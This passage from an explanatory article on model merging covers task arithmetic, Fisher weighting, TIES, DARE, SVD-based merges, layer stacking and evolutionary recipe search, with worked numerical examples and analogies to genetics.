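which has the whole common part and half of each private part. With n parents, the average is

base + c + (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

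This is the 1/N dilution that Gilestro compared with blending inheritance, and it affects only what the parents do not share. Task arithmetic gives

base + s × n × c + s × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

With s = 1, each private part keeps its full strength, but the common part becomes n times too strong.

For example, suppose two parents differ from their base by τ₁ = (0.2, 0.4, 0) and τ₂ = (0.2, 0, 0.4). They share the change at the first position. The average, (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), keeps the shared change at full strength but halves the change unique to each parent. The sum, (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), keeps the unique changes at full strength but doubles the shared one. The table gives the strength of each part relative to a single parent.

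| Parents | s | Common part | Each private part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 (average) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.125 (average) | 1 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

No single value of s keeps both the common and private parts at full strength unless the common part is zero. This hardly matters in a soup, because the parents have all learned the same task. Most of what is useful is probably common, while many of the private differences come from accidents such as the order of the training images. Averaging keeps the common part and shrinks the private differences. This would also explain why Wortsman and colleagues found that two models gained more from averaging when the angle between their task vectors was closer to 90 degrees, since those models have more private differences to shrink.

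Parents trained on different tasks can lose more from averaging, because the changes private to each parent contain its specialist skills. Accuracy may still survive a partial loss of those changes. Suppose that the base model gives the right label for a picture a score of 2.0 and a wrong label 2.6, and that fine-tuning raises the right label's score by 2. If half of the change survives and the score rises in proportion, the right label scores 3.0 and the model picks it. If only an eighth survives, the right label scores 2.25 and the model picks the wrong one. Averaging two parents can therefore halve each private change with hardly any loss of accuracy, while a plain average of eight may reduce accuracy much more.

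The cosine between two task vectors roughly measures how much they share. If the vectors have equal length, and their private parts are perpendicular to each other and to c, the cosine equals the common part's share of the squared length. Ilharco and colleagues found that most of their task vectors were close to perpendicular. The main exceptions were between digit-reading tasks and between two sets of satellite photographs. But even a small overlap adds up over many vectors. With a cosine of 0.1, the common part is 0.32 times as long as a whole task vector, and adding eight such vectors with s = 1 makes the common part 2.5 times as long as one task vector.

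### Parents of unequal length

Suppose two task vectors are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 5. We can write them as (1, 0) and (0, 5). Their average is (0.5, 2.5), which has length 2.55. Its cosine with the shorter vector is 0.5 / 2.55 = 0.20 and with the longer one is 2.5 / 2.55 = 0.98, so the merged model has moved almost entirely in the longer vector's direction.

Averaging halves both parents' changes, so the shorter vector loses the same fraction of its length as the longer one. But any effect the longer vector has on the first parent's task comes from a change five times as large as the one that supports that task. A vector's length depends on the learning rate and the amount of training as well as on what the model learned, so a short vector may hold something important, such as safety training.

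Rescaling the vectors to equal length before adding them raises both cosines to 0.71. But shrinking the longer vector to length 1 leaves only a fifth of its change, which the merge then dilutes further. Stretching the shorter one to length 5 moves that parent far beyond the weights its developers trained and tested. A gentler option is to give each parent its own coefficient and choose the values by testing.

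Comparisons of length should use the task vectors rather than the complete models. For example, *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) tested a formula that sets each parent's coefficient without training. When applied to the complete weights, the formula gave coefficients within 0.02% of being equal, presumably because the base model's weights, which all the parents share, are much larger than the differences between parents.

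### Weight disentanglement

If the common part were the only problem, then adding perpendicular task vectors with s = 1 would reproduce every specialist. It usually doesn't, because one parent's changes can alter how the network handles another parent's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the absence of such effects weight disentanglement. For two parents whose tasks involve different inputs, it requires that

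f(x; base + s₁τ₁ + s₂τ₂) equals
- f(x; base + s₁τ₁) if x belongs to the first task,
- f(x; base + s₂τ₂) if x belongs to the second,
- f(x; base) if x belongs to neither,

where f(x; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ for input x. Each task vector changes the model's answers on its own task and nowhere else.

To measure departures from this ideal, they gave the first task's images to the merged model and to a model with only the first task vector, and measured the fraction of images on which the two gave different answers. They did the same for the second task and added the two fractions. In CLIP this error was small near the base model and grew when the coefficients exceeded 1. A merged model can have a low error and still perform poorly, because it may be matching a single-task model that performs poorly.

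Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the eight-task merge with specialists trained from the same random weights. For the weakest version of CLIP's image network, the specialists averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. Sharing a starting point was therefore not enough for the merge to work, which agrees with Frankle and colleagues' finding that copies made at the very start of training usually end up separated by a barrier.

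*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that disentanglement describes successful task arithmetic but doesn't explain why it works. The paper traces both disentanglement and perpendicular weight vectors to one underlying property of the model, and proposes a fine-tuning method that encourages the vectors to be perpendicular. Because the method applies during fine-tuning, it helps people who train the parent models themselves but not those who download finished ones.

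### The linear explanation and its limits

An earlier explanation held that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network's output changes almost in proportion to them. Near the base model,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; base) + (θ − base) · ∇f(x; base),

where ∇f lists how much the output changes for a small change in each weight. The right-hand side is the tangent-space approximation, which replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at the base model. If it were exact, the effects of two task vectors on any output would simply add up.

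The toy network that multiplies its input by w and then by v shows how the approximation fails. Suppose both weights are 1 in the base model, one parent changes w to 2, and the other changes v to 2. The task vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, and each parent doubles its input. The linear approximation predicts that adding both vectors will triple the input, but the merged network has w = v = 2 and quadruples it. If both vectors are scaled by s = 0.1, the prediction is almost right, since the merged network multiplies its input by 1.21 and the approximation gives 1.2.

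Nonlinear functions inside the network cause another kind of failure. Wang, Ma and colleagues note in *Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging* (2024) that when a unit receives numbers of equal size but opposite sign in the two parents, averaging the weights can cancel the signal, as it did in the swapped ReLU networks.

Wang and colleagues also calculate that averaging two models halves the variance of their weights, which they consider a form of regularisation (a restraint on extreme weights that often helps a model handle new data). The calculation assumes that the two sets of weights are independent, but parents fine-tuned from the same base have nearly identical weights. Averaging them therefore shrinks the changes unique to each parent and leaves most of each weight's value unchanged.

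Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the linear explanation by applying ordinary task vectors to a version of CLIP that follows the tangent-space formula exactly. If fine-tuning had been nearly linear, this version would have performed about as well as ordinary CLIP. But for the weakest CLIP model, average accuracy after merging eight tasks was 57.1% in the linear version and 71.4% in the ordinary one. Task arithmetic therefore depends partly on effects that the linear approximation leaves out.

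However, the linear version kept 81.9% of its own specialists' accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the original model, so it interfered less but started from worse specialists. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the linear version itself, which produced much better specialists. Merging these raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 76.5%, and from 85.1% to 88.5% for the strongest CLIP model. Linearity alone does not prevent interference, because the effects of two task vectors can add up perfectly while each still changes the model's output on the other's task. In CLIP, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the linear version handled satellite photographs mainly through patterns that were much weaker on pictures of cars.

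The linear approximation can still be useful for parent models that stay close together. If networks were perfectly linear in their weights, averaging two models' weights would give the same accuracy as ensembling them. When Ilharco and colleagues averaged pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models, the accuracies of the averaged models and the corresponding ensembles had a correlation of 0.99, with the ensembles slightly more accurate.

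### Task vectors as gradients

A different explanation starts from how training works. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, study full-batch gradient descent, which looks at all the training data before each change to the weights. After one such step with learning rate η, a parent's task vector is exactly

τ = −η × ∇L(base),

where ∇L, the gradient, is the direction in which that task's loss rises fastest. Adding several of these vectors with coefficient s gives the same model as a single step of joint training on all the tasks, with learning rate s × η.

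The equivalence fails at later steps because each parent trains without the others' changes. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which is 0 in the base, and two tasks that both have the loss ½(w − 1)², so the best value is 1. With η = 0.5, the first step moves each parent to 0.5. Adding the two changes with s = 1 gives 1, as does one step of joint training. The second step moves each parent to 0.75, so the sum is 1.5, while joint training stays at 1 because the loss is already zero. If both parents finish training, each reaches 1 and the sum is 2, which is as far from the best value as the base was. The whole change is common to both parents, so this is another case of the doubled common part, which s = 0.5 corrects.

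Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap between merging and joint training depends on the square of the step size η and on the curvature of the losses, so the gap is small when the steps are small. Their theorem treats each epoch (a pass through the training data) as one full-batch step, whereas ordinary training makes many smaller updates per epoch. The theorem also doesn't cover Adam and similar optimisers, which usually set the size of each update, and their explicit bound on the gap applies only to simple feed-forward networks.

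Their experiments suggest that the idea holds approximately even where the theorem doesn't apply. On seven image tasks, merging specialists after one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The gradients from the first five epochs also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.8 to the first epoch's gradient. Ilharco and colleagues had already seen task vectors settle into nearly their final direction early in fine-tuning, and merges reach nearly full accuracy when the parents had been fine-tuned for only a few hundred steps. If earlier versions of the parents were saved, they are therefore worth merging too, since the best specialists may not produce the best merged model.

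There is also a general reason to expect shorter task vectors to merge better. Song and Zheng give a standard limit on how far the loss of a plain average can exceed the average of the parents' losses:

excess loss ≤ K × ‖A − B‖² / 8,

where A and B are the parents' weights and K limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Doubling the length of both task vectors quadruples the limit. K is hard to determine for a large network, so the formula cannot tell anyone whether a particular merge will work.

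### Choosing the scaling coefficient

If s is too low, the merged model stays close to the base and loses most of what its parents learned. Raising s too far makes the common part too strong and increases interference, and the model can lose abilities the base already had. Ilharco and colleagues found that values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, but the best value varied enough between merges that they recommend testing it each time. Testing takes little compute compared with tuning most training settings, because changing s requires no retraining.

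Adding n perpendicular task vectors of equal length produces a vector √n times as long as each one, and any component they share makes it longer still. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026), whose merge rule also has a single scaling coefficient, reports that the best value of the coefficient fell as the number of tasks rose, and says the likely reason is that the combined change grew.

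*Change Partners at Every Layer* (2026) describes a search for the coefficient s. It starts with s = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 and tests each merged model on validation data, which must be separate from the final test data. If the lowest or highest value performs best, the search continues in that direction, down to 0.02 or up to 4.0. If two values tie, it chooses the smaller one. For one rule that alters the task vectors before combining them, 23 runs ended at the upper limit of 4.0, so the best value may have been higher still. A coefficient that suits one merge rule may be quite wrong for another.

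A merged model can have good average accuracy and still do badly on one task. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) reports task arithmetic results for an intermediate version of CLIP on the same eight kinds of images. Average accuracy was highest at s = 0.2 and far lower at s = 1. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 improved accuracy on photographs of house numbers by 6.4 points, but accuracy on a dataset with hundreds of kinds of scenes fell from 68.3% to 28.3%. In Ilharco and colleagues' tests, even the weakest version of CLIP scored 63.2% on those scenes without fine-tuning. Handwritten digits, like house numbers, did better at 0.5. The task vectors for these two tasks overlap, so a larger sum may have strengthened what they share at the expense of the other tasks.

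Not every merge is so sensitive. *MOMO* (2026), which merges models for analysing orbital images of Mars, reports largely stable results for s between 0.1 and 1.0, although results on most datasets worsened once s passed a certain point. A tester can tell which case applies by plotting each task's score against s. If the curves peak at very different values, no single coefficient will suit all the parents. The plot should also include any disposition that matters, such as refusal.

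Choosing a separate coefficient for each parent gives more control but makes the search much larger. In the experiments with sketches and photographs, Ilharco and colleagues gained another 0.7 points by choosing three coefficients separately, but this took about 1,000 trial models instead of about 10 for a single coefficient. Ten values for each of eight parents would make 100 million combinations. *CABS+* (2026) notes that coefficients must still be chosen when task vectors are perpendicular, and warns that a few high-scoring tasks often dominate the choice.

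*αTransfer* (2026) divides the ways of searching this larger space into two groups. Some methods build and test many merged models, using evolutionary search or statistical guesses about which combination to try next, and they need more compute as the model gets larger. The others calculate gradients for the coefficients, which takes fewer trials but requires holding several fine-tuned models in memory at once. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* used the second approach in one run, learning a separate coefficient for each of 50 tasks from labelled examples. With these coefficients, the strongest CLIP model averaged 62.59 across the tasks, compared with 59.59 for the paper's own weighting method. On the weakest tasks, it scored 32.1 rather than 24.3.

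## Rules that choose between the parents' values

A scaling coefficient multiplies a parent's whole task vector, so it shrinks useful and accidental changes alike. Other rules treat parts of the vector differently. Some apply to each weight separately, some apply to patterns that run through a whole matrix, and layer stacking copies complete layers.

### Fisher-weighted averaging

Suppose that parent A has the weight 0.2 at some position and parent B has 0.6, but A's answers depend heavily on this weight and B's hardly at all. A plain average moves both values equally far. Matena and Raffel, in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, give more say to the parent that needs the weight more. For two parents their rule is

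merged = [(1 − λ) × F_A × a + λ × F_B × b] / [(1 − λ) × F_A + λ × F_B],

where a and b are the parents' weights at one position and F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight alters the parent's predictions. To estimate F, a program runs the parent on examples from its own training data, calculates how fast the logarithm of each answer's probability changes with the weight, squares the result, and averages over answers and examples. If F_A = 9, F_B = 1 and λ = 0.5, the merged weight is (9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.24, much closer to A's value than the plain average of 0.4.

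The formula comes from treating each parent's weight as the peak of a bell curve of plausible values and looking for the value that is most probable under both curves together. With λ = 0.5, that means minimising

½F_A(w − a)² + ½F_B(w − b)².

The slope of this expression is F_A(w − a) + F_B(w − b), which is zero at the Fisher-weighted average. The parent with the larger F has the narrower curve, so the merged weight is closer to that parent's value. If the curves are equally wide, the merged weight is the plain average.

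Almost every weight in the result is a blend of the parents' values. One exception is weights that hardly matter to any parent. Their F is close to zero in every parent, so the formula would divide by almost zero, and Matena and Raffel instead copy the value from one parent chosen in advance. The rule also leaves unchanged any output layer that belongs to only one parent's task.

Estimating F on a set of examples takes about as much computation as training on them. The examples must also come from the parents' training data, which people who download finished models often don't have. A full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store, so Matena and Raffel keep only the entry for each weight by itself and lose the information about how weights interact.

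Suppose the toy network that multiplies its input by w and then by v has two parents, A with w = 1 and v = 3, and B with w = 3 and v = 1. The output changes with w at a rate proportional to v, so F for w is proportional to v², which is 9 in parent A and 1 in parent B. For v, the values are 1 in parent A and 9 in parent B. The merged network therefore has w = (9 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 1.2 and v = (1 × 3 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.2, so it multiplies its input by 1.44. Both parents multiply by 3 and their plain average multiplies by 4, so Fisher weighting does worse here than plain averaging. Matena and Raffel warn that the method may work poorly when the parents are far apart. They merge only models with the same starting weights, and for those it generally beat plain averaging.

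### TIES: trim, elect, average

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, start from two ways in which averaging damages a useful change. A parent that barely moved the weight dilutes the change, and a parent that moved it the other way cancels it. Their rule has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. At each position, add the changes that remain and take the sign of the total.
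3. Average. At each position, take the mean of the changes that have the elected sign, leaving out the zeros and the changes with the other sign.

The program then multiplies the result by the scaling coefficient s and adds it to the base model. The table shows an example with two task vectors of four entries each, where the program keeps the larger half of each vector's entries.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
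|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ_A | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| τ_B | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.01 |
| τ_A after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| τ_B after trimming | 0.6 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | none | − | none |
| TIES result | 0.7 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.015 |

At the first position, the parents' changes have the same sign, so TIES blends them. At the third, the changes sum to 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so TIES keeps the negative change, B's, in full and discards A's. A plain average would give −0.2, which is less than a quarter of B's change and in the opposite direction to A's. At the other two positions, the merged model returns to the base value. B's change of 0.3 is lost there because it was small compared with B's other changes, even though A's change was also small.

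B's value passes exactly only if s = 1. Yadav and colleagues recommend s = 1, with the largest 20% of changes, when there is no validation data. Setting a tuned s back to 1 lowered the score of a merged text model from 74.5 to 72.0, and that of a set of small add-on modules from 70.7 to 65.5. In such tuned merges, even a change that has no competitor is enlarged or reduced.

Yadav and colleagues found that eleven fine-tuned models performed about as well when trimmed to the largest 20% of their weight changes as they did with all of them. Performance fell steadily as more of these large changes had their signs flipped at random, but flipping the signs of the smaller changes had little effect.

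The election can pick the wrong sign. Yadav and colleagues trained one model on all eleven tasks together and used its signs in place of the elected ones. This raised the merged model's average score from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1, so most of the gap between the two models came from badly chosen signs. This isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who has the jointly trained model doesn't need the merge.

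One likely source of error is that larger changes count for more in the election. With changes of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.9, the elected sign is negative even though two of the three parents have positive changes. Trimming leaves every parent the same number of changes, but the election compares their raw sizes, so a parent with a short task vector will tend to lose its conflicts with a heavily trained specialist. Safety training that moved the weights only slightly would therefore be at a disadvantage. A small difference in one parent's change can also make the merged change jump. If B's third change had been −0.4, the total would have been +0.1 and the merged change would have been A's 0.5.

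This resembles dominance in genetics, where one variant hides the effect of another. But a pea plant carries two copies of each gene, so a hidden variant can reappear in its descendants. A merged model stores only one number at each position, so A's change of 0.5 is lost from it and from everything made from it, unless someone goes back to A's file.

### DARE: drop at random, rescale the rest

TIES chooses the changes to keep by size. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, choose them by lot. DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p, the drop rate, and divides the ones that remain by 1 − p. A change δ therefore becomes

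- 0, with probability p,
- δ / (1 − p), with probability 1 − p.

Its expected value is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ / (1 − p) = δ.

The two factors of 1 − p cancel, so the update is unchanged on average. Without rescaling, the average update would be (1 − p)δ, a tenth of its original size when p = 0.9. The same holds for a layer's output, because matrix multiplication only multiplies the changes by inputs and adds the results. If the layer's original changes add δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … to one output, the expected addition after DARE is the same sum. Yu and colleagues found that dropping 30% or 40% of the changes without rescaling noticeably harmed the models, but with rescaling they could often drop 90%, and 99% in the largest models.

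The proof concerns an average over many random draws, but a merge uses only one. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.002 becomes 0 nine times in ten and 0.02 otherwise. The result has a standard deviation of √(p / (1 − p)) × 0.002 = 0.006, three times the original change. The method still works because a layer adds up many such terms, and their errors partly cancel. If 10,000 terms of equal size push an output in the same direction, the standard deviation of their sum is 3% of its expected value at p = 0.9 and about 10% at p = 0.99. Terms that push in different directions leave a smaller sum and a larger relative error. Larger models add up more terms, which probably helps explain why Yu and colleagues found that they tolerate higher drop rates.

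DARE also depends on the changes being small. In Yu and colleagues' language models, ordinary fine-tuning changed most weights by less than 0.002. Continued pretraining, a long further round of training on general data, changed some by around 0.03, and DARE then failed. Dropping complete weights instead of changes worked far worse, and removing only 10% of them could bring a model's scores close to zero.

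DARE resets most weights to their base values and magnifies the parent's learned changes to the others. This alters every individual change but approximately preserves the combined effect of many changes on a layer's output.

DARE prepares each parent's task vector for another rule, such as task arithmetic or TIES. Yu and colleagues suggest that it reduces interference, since sparse changes seldom overlap. With two parents and p = 0.9, changes from both survive at only 1% of positions, a change from just one survives at 18%, and none survives at 81%. On average, however, DARE followed by task arithmetic adds s × (δ_A + δ_B) at each position, exactly as task arithmetic does alone. Even when the parents' changes are at different positions, they still affect the same outputs. Any improvement over plain task arithmetic with the same s must come from the network's nonlinear steps or from a lucky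 random draw, which is a reason to test several random seeds. DARE can make a more systematic difference when combined with TIES, because it alters which changes are counted when TIES elects a sign at each position.

### Merging directions instead of single weights

TIES and DARE handle each weight separately, although a layer's weights act together. Singular value decomposition (SVD) offers another way to divide up a change. It writes the matrix of changes in a layer, Δ, as a sum of simple parts, which *ResMerge* (2026) gives as

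Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ….

Each part detects one pattern, v, in the layer's input and adds another pattern, u, to its output, with a strength set by the singular value σ. A single part usually affects every entry in the matrix. A rank-4 LoRA adapter has at most four such parts for each matrix it changes.

Crisostomi describes a method called Task Singular Vectors, which keeps only the strongest patterns in each parent's fine-tuning changes, then adjusts them so that different parents' patterns are perpendicular. Dropping the weaker patterns loses little because the changes are close to low-rank. Storing each specialist's changes in this reduced form, without merging them, divided their size by the number of tasks and kept 99% of the accuracy.

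Suppose parent A's main part detects the input pattern (1, 0) and parent B's detects (0.6, 0.8). The product of the two patterns is 0.6, so an input meant for A also sets off B's change at 0.6 of its full strength, and vice versa. The second step replaces these patterns with the nearest perpendicular pair, (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). An input meant for A then sets off A's change at 0.95 and B's at 0.32. Each parent's response to its own inputs falls by 5%, and the unwanted response falls by almost half. The method treats the output patterns in the same way. Crisostomi found that the two steps together helped more than the sum of their separate effects, and that accuracy rose as the measured overlap fell in merges of 8, 14 and 20 image tasks.

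The cosine between whole task vectors can miss overlap of this kind. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Marczak and colleagues in which the overall cosine was small but the strongest parts overlapped considerably. A cosine over millions of weights averages the strong parts with many weak ones, which may be one reason it predicts the success of a merge poorly.

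Researchers disagree about which parts to keep. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* points out that the error from dropping a part depends on the inputs as well as on σ. A weak part that detects something common in the task's data can matter more than a strong part that detects something rare, so the paper chooses directions by their effect on real inputs. *ResMerge*, which merges models trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), reverses the usual preference by building the merge mainly from the weaker parts and adding the strongest ones selectively. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) applies the division into common and private parts layer by layer. It treats the strongest directions of the parents' summed changes as common, then looks for each parent's own directions in what is left over.

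KnOTS is a related method for adapters. According to *No Task Left Behind* (2025), it joins the parents' low-rank matrices, decomposes the result, and averages the input patterns from that decomposition.

In all of these methods, the merged model inherits directions. A parent's strong part may come through almost unchanged, and would be completely unchanged if it were already perpendicular to the other parent's parts and s were 1. The individual weights do change, because every entry in the merged matrix is a sum of contributions from both parents.

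### Stacking whole layers

Layer stacking, which hobbyists call frankenmerging, puts the parents' layers in a new sequence. Each layer is either copied unchanged or left out. Because the procedure never combines the parents' weights, the parents don't need a common base, as *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) notes. However, each layer must accept input of the same length as the previous layer's output. The same paper observes that nearly everyone had been using similar recipes, with very little trial and error.

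A model from April 2026 is a good test of whether intact pieces work together. Hessling's *Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged (Healed)* describes a stack of two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model from Alibaba. A developer known as Jackrong had trained the first to imitate the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus and the second to imitate GLM-5.1. Hessling placed all 32 layers of the second after all 32 layers of the first, making a 64-layer model with about 18 billion weights. The final output layer and the table that turns words into numbers came from the first parent.

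The raw stack could hold a conversation and call software tools, but its code sometimes had missing brackets and malformed blocks. Hessling then trained an adapter on it for 1,000 steps, which took about 14 hours on one graphics card. The scores come from the developer's own 44 tests.

| | Programming tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| First parent (9 billion weights) | 13 of 15 | 41 of 44 |
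| Raw stack | 11 of 15 | 39 of 44 |
| Stack after further training | 12 of 15 | 40 of 44 |

Differences of one or two tests are too small to rank these models, but the results don't suggest that doubling the number of layers helped. Hessling highlights a different comparison, in which the repaired stack beat a newer Qwen model with 35 billion weights by 40 tests to 38. He also reports that the repaired stack passed 62 of 63 checks on six web-page programs, a kind of task in which the raw stack had produced broken code. One of the six, a Snake game, passed 11 of 12 checks. *Frankenstein AI outperforms rival models* (Shah, 2026) reports another attempt at a Snake game, in which the model reasoned for forty minutes and reached its output limit without producing working code.

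Hessling attributes the garbling to the join, where the thirty-third layer receives output from layers trained on one style of reasoning, though its own training prepared it for different input. In his notes, he cites as evidence the loss during the repair, which fell from 1.02 to 0.72 in the first 100 steps and ended at 0.64. The explanation is plausible, but the loss would also have fallen if an undamaged model had been learning Jackrong's examples for the first time. Giving one of the parents the same training would help separate the two effects.

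The thirty-third layer of the stack is the second parent's first layer. In its original model, it received the numbers for individual words, but in the stack it receives the output of 32 other layers. This mismatch would occur even if the two parents were identical, so the difference in reasoning style may not be the main trouble either.

An experiment without the mismatch fits that reading. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) combined the lower layers of an aligned model (one fine-tuned to suit human preferences) with the upper layers of its own base model, keeping each layer at its original depth. They tried every cutting point in two models with about 7 billion weights, LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5, and the merged models worked without further training. As the share of aligned layers grew, the content of the LLaMA merges'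 answers generally became less varied, moving from the base model's level towards the aligned model's, and their translations and summaries generally improved. The quality results for Qwen are harder to interpret because the aligned model scored below its base, probably because it lacked its usual prompt format.

Some of the stacks also used a wider range of wording than either parent, so even an intact set of layers can produce a trait that neither parent had. Depth is the larger difference between the two experiments, but Sumita and colleagues' parents were also only one round of fine-tuning apart, whereas Hessling's were two rounds apart.

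### Linked genes and separated layers

Genes that lie close together on a chromosome are linked, meaning that they are usually inherited together, because the exchange of segments rarely separates them. Linkage matters when variants of these genes work only in combination. Females of the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio memnon* imitate several distasteful species, and variants on a short stretch of one chromosome determine both their wing pattern and whether their wings have tails. A female with one species' pattern and another's tails would resemble neither, even though each variant was intact. Hessling's raw stack had a similar problem, because its layers were sound but nobody had trained them in that combination.

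The comparison with recombination fits Sumita and colleagues' merges better than Hessling's. Their cut exchanges corresponding segments, as chromosomes do, and leaves one layer at each position. Hessling's stack contains every position twice, so it is closer to a duplication of the whole genome. A duplicated gene can usually still work wherever it lies, because its product moves about the cell, but a layer can act only on the output of the layer before it, so whether it works depends partly on its position.

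Over many generations, selection can also shape linkage by favouring chromosomes on which cooperating variants lie close together or in a segment that rarely recombines. Training doesn't arrange a network so that it can be cut safely, and the person stacking the layers chooses where to cut.

The two cases differ most in what happens to a bad combination. A butterfly with mismatched wings cannot change its genes, and birds are more likely to eat it. Hessling could train his stack until most of the garbling stopped. But that training changed the attention and feed-forward weights throughout the model, and the published files round the weights to a few bits each, so the downloadable version no longer contains exact copies of either parent's layers.

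## Searching for merge recipes by evolution

There are more ways to stack two 32-layer models than anyone could try, and even a simple sum of task vectors may need a separate coefficient for every parent. People who merge models long made such choices by intuition. An evolutionary search instead builds a batch of candidates, measures each one's fitness by its score on a set of questions, keeps the better ones, and varies or combines them to make the next batch.

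Evolutionary merging can refer to two designs. In the first, the candidates are recipes, such as a list of mixing weights or an order of layers. The parent models stay fixed, and the program can discard each merged model after scoring it. This is a way of tuning settings, much like the search for a scaling coefficient. In the second, the candidates are the models themselves. Only this design resembles breeding, because a good merge joins the population as a possible parent of later ones.

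### Evolving the recipe

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* is the best-known example of the first design. In it, Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI set out to build a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They used DARE and TIES to merge three models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, an open language model, one for Japanese and two for mathematics in English. Each parent had two numbers, the weight on its task vector and the density (the share of its changes that DARE keeps), so a complete recipe had six. They also tried separate numbers for groups of layers but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to having little data.

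The search used CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws candidate recipes from a bell-shaped distribution. After scoring each batch, it moves the distribution's centre towards the best recipes and stretches the distribution in directions that have recently brought improvement. With six numbers to tune, the batch size was 4 + ⌊3 ln 6⌋ = 9, and the search tried 1,000 recipes. Fitness was accuracy on 1,069 school mathematics problems translated into Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The table gives scores on 250 other problems and on a set of general Japanese tests.

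| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| First mathematics parent | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Second mathematics parent | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE and TIES without a search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Evolved mixing recipe | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved layer order | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches combined | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The scores are dated, since the parent models are from 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-4 already scored 78.8 on the same problems. The comparison between the rows is still valid. With 250 problems, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the evolved recipe's lead over its parents or over the merge made without a search. The difference between 52.0 and 55.2 is only eight problems, which could easily be chance.

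Much of the gain probably came from combining skills the parents already had. The first mathematics parent scored 83.2 on English problems of this kind, so it scored only 18.4 in Japanese largely because it failed to understand the question or to reply in the right language.

The evolved recipe was also sensible. Its three weights added up to nearly 2, so it amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. From the scores alone, the search arrived at a density that kept an unusually large share of the Japanese parent's changes. This suited the parent, whose ancestor had gone through continued pretraining on 100 billion word-pieces of Japanese, because Yu and colleagues had found that DARE fails on changes of that size.

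### Evolving the order of the layers

Akiba and colleagues call mixing weights a search in parameter space and stacking layers a search in data-flow space. In data-flow space, filling 60 slots from 64 layers, with the option of leaving a slot empty, gives 65⁶⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁰⁹. They reduced this to 2¹⁹², about 6 × 10⁵⁷, by laying out both parents' layers in their original order, repeating the row three times, and letting the search switch each of the 192 slots on or off. They started the search near a complete copy of one parent so that early candidates would not produce nonsense.

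It also evolved a multiplier for the numbers passing between layers that had not been neighbours before. This partly corrects the kind of mismatch found in Hessling's raw stack. Setting all the multipliers to 1 in the finished model cut its performance by more than 20%.

After the search had tried 12,800 candidates, the best stack of layers made directly from two parents scored 6.4 points higher in mathematics than the better parent. It did worse than both parents in general Japanese, which the fitness score did not measure. In a similar experiment with larger models, the search skipped layer 30 of a mathematics model. Removing only that layer from the original model raised its score from 8% to 10%. Akiba and colleagues take this as a sign that the search can detect harmful layers, but the gain was only five more correct answers on 250 problems.

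### Selection also uses data

Neither search used gradients to adjust the merged model's weights, but the search for a mixing recipe did use data. It scored 1,000 candidates on 1,069 problems with known answers, which meant checking more than a million replies. The answers influenced the final weights by determining which recipes survived, so the claim that such merging works "without data", which people sometimes make, needs qualifying.

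Selection gets less information from each reply than training does, because a fitness score is one number for the whole candidate, while a gradient gives a direction of change for every weight. A search of this size can therefore tune six numbers, but not the seven billion weights of a model.

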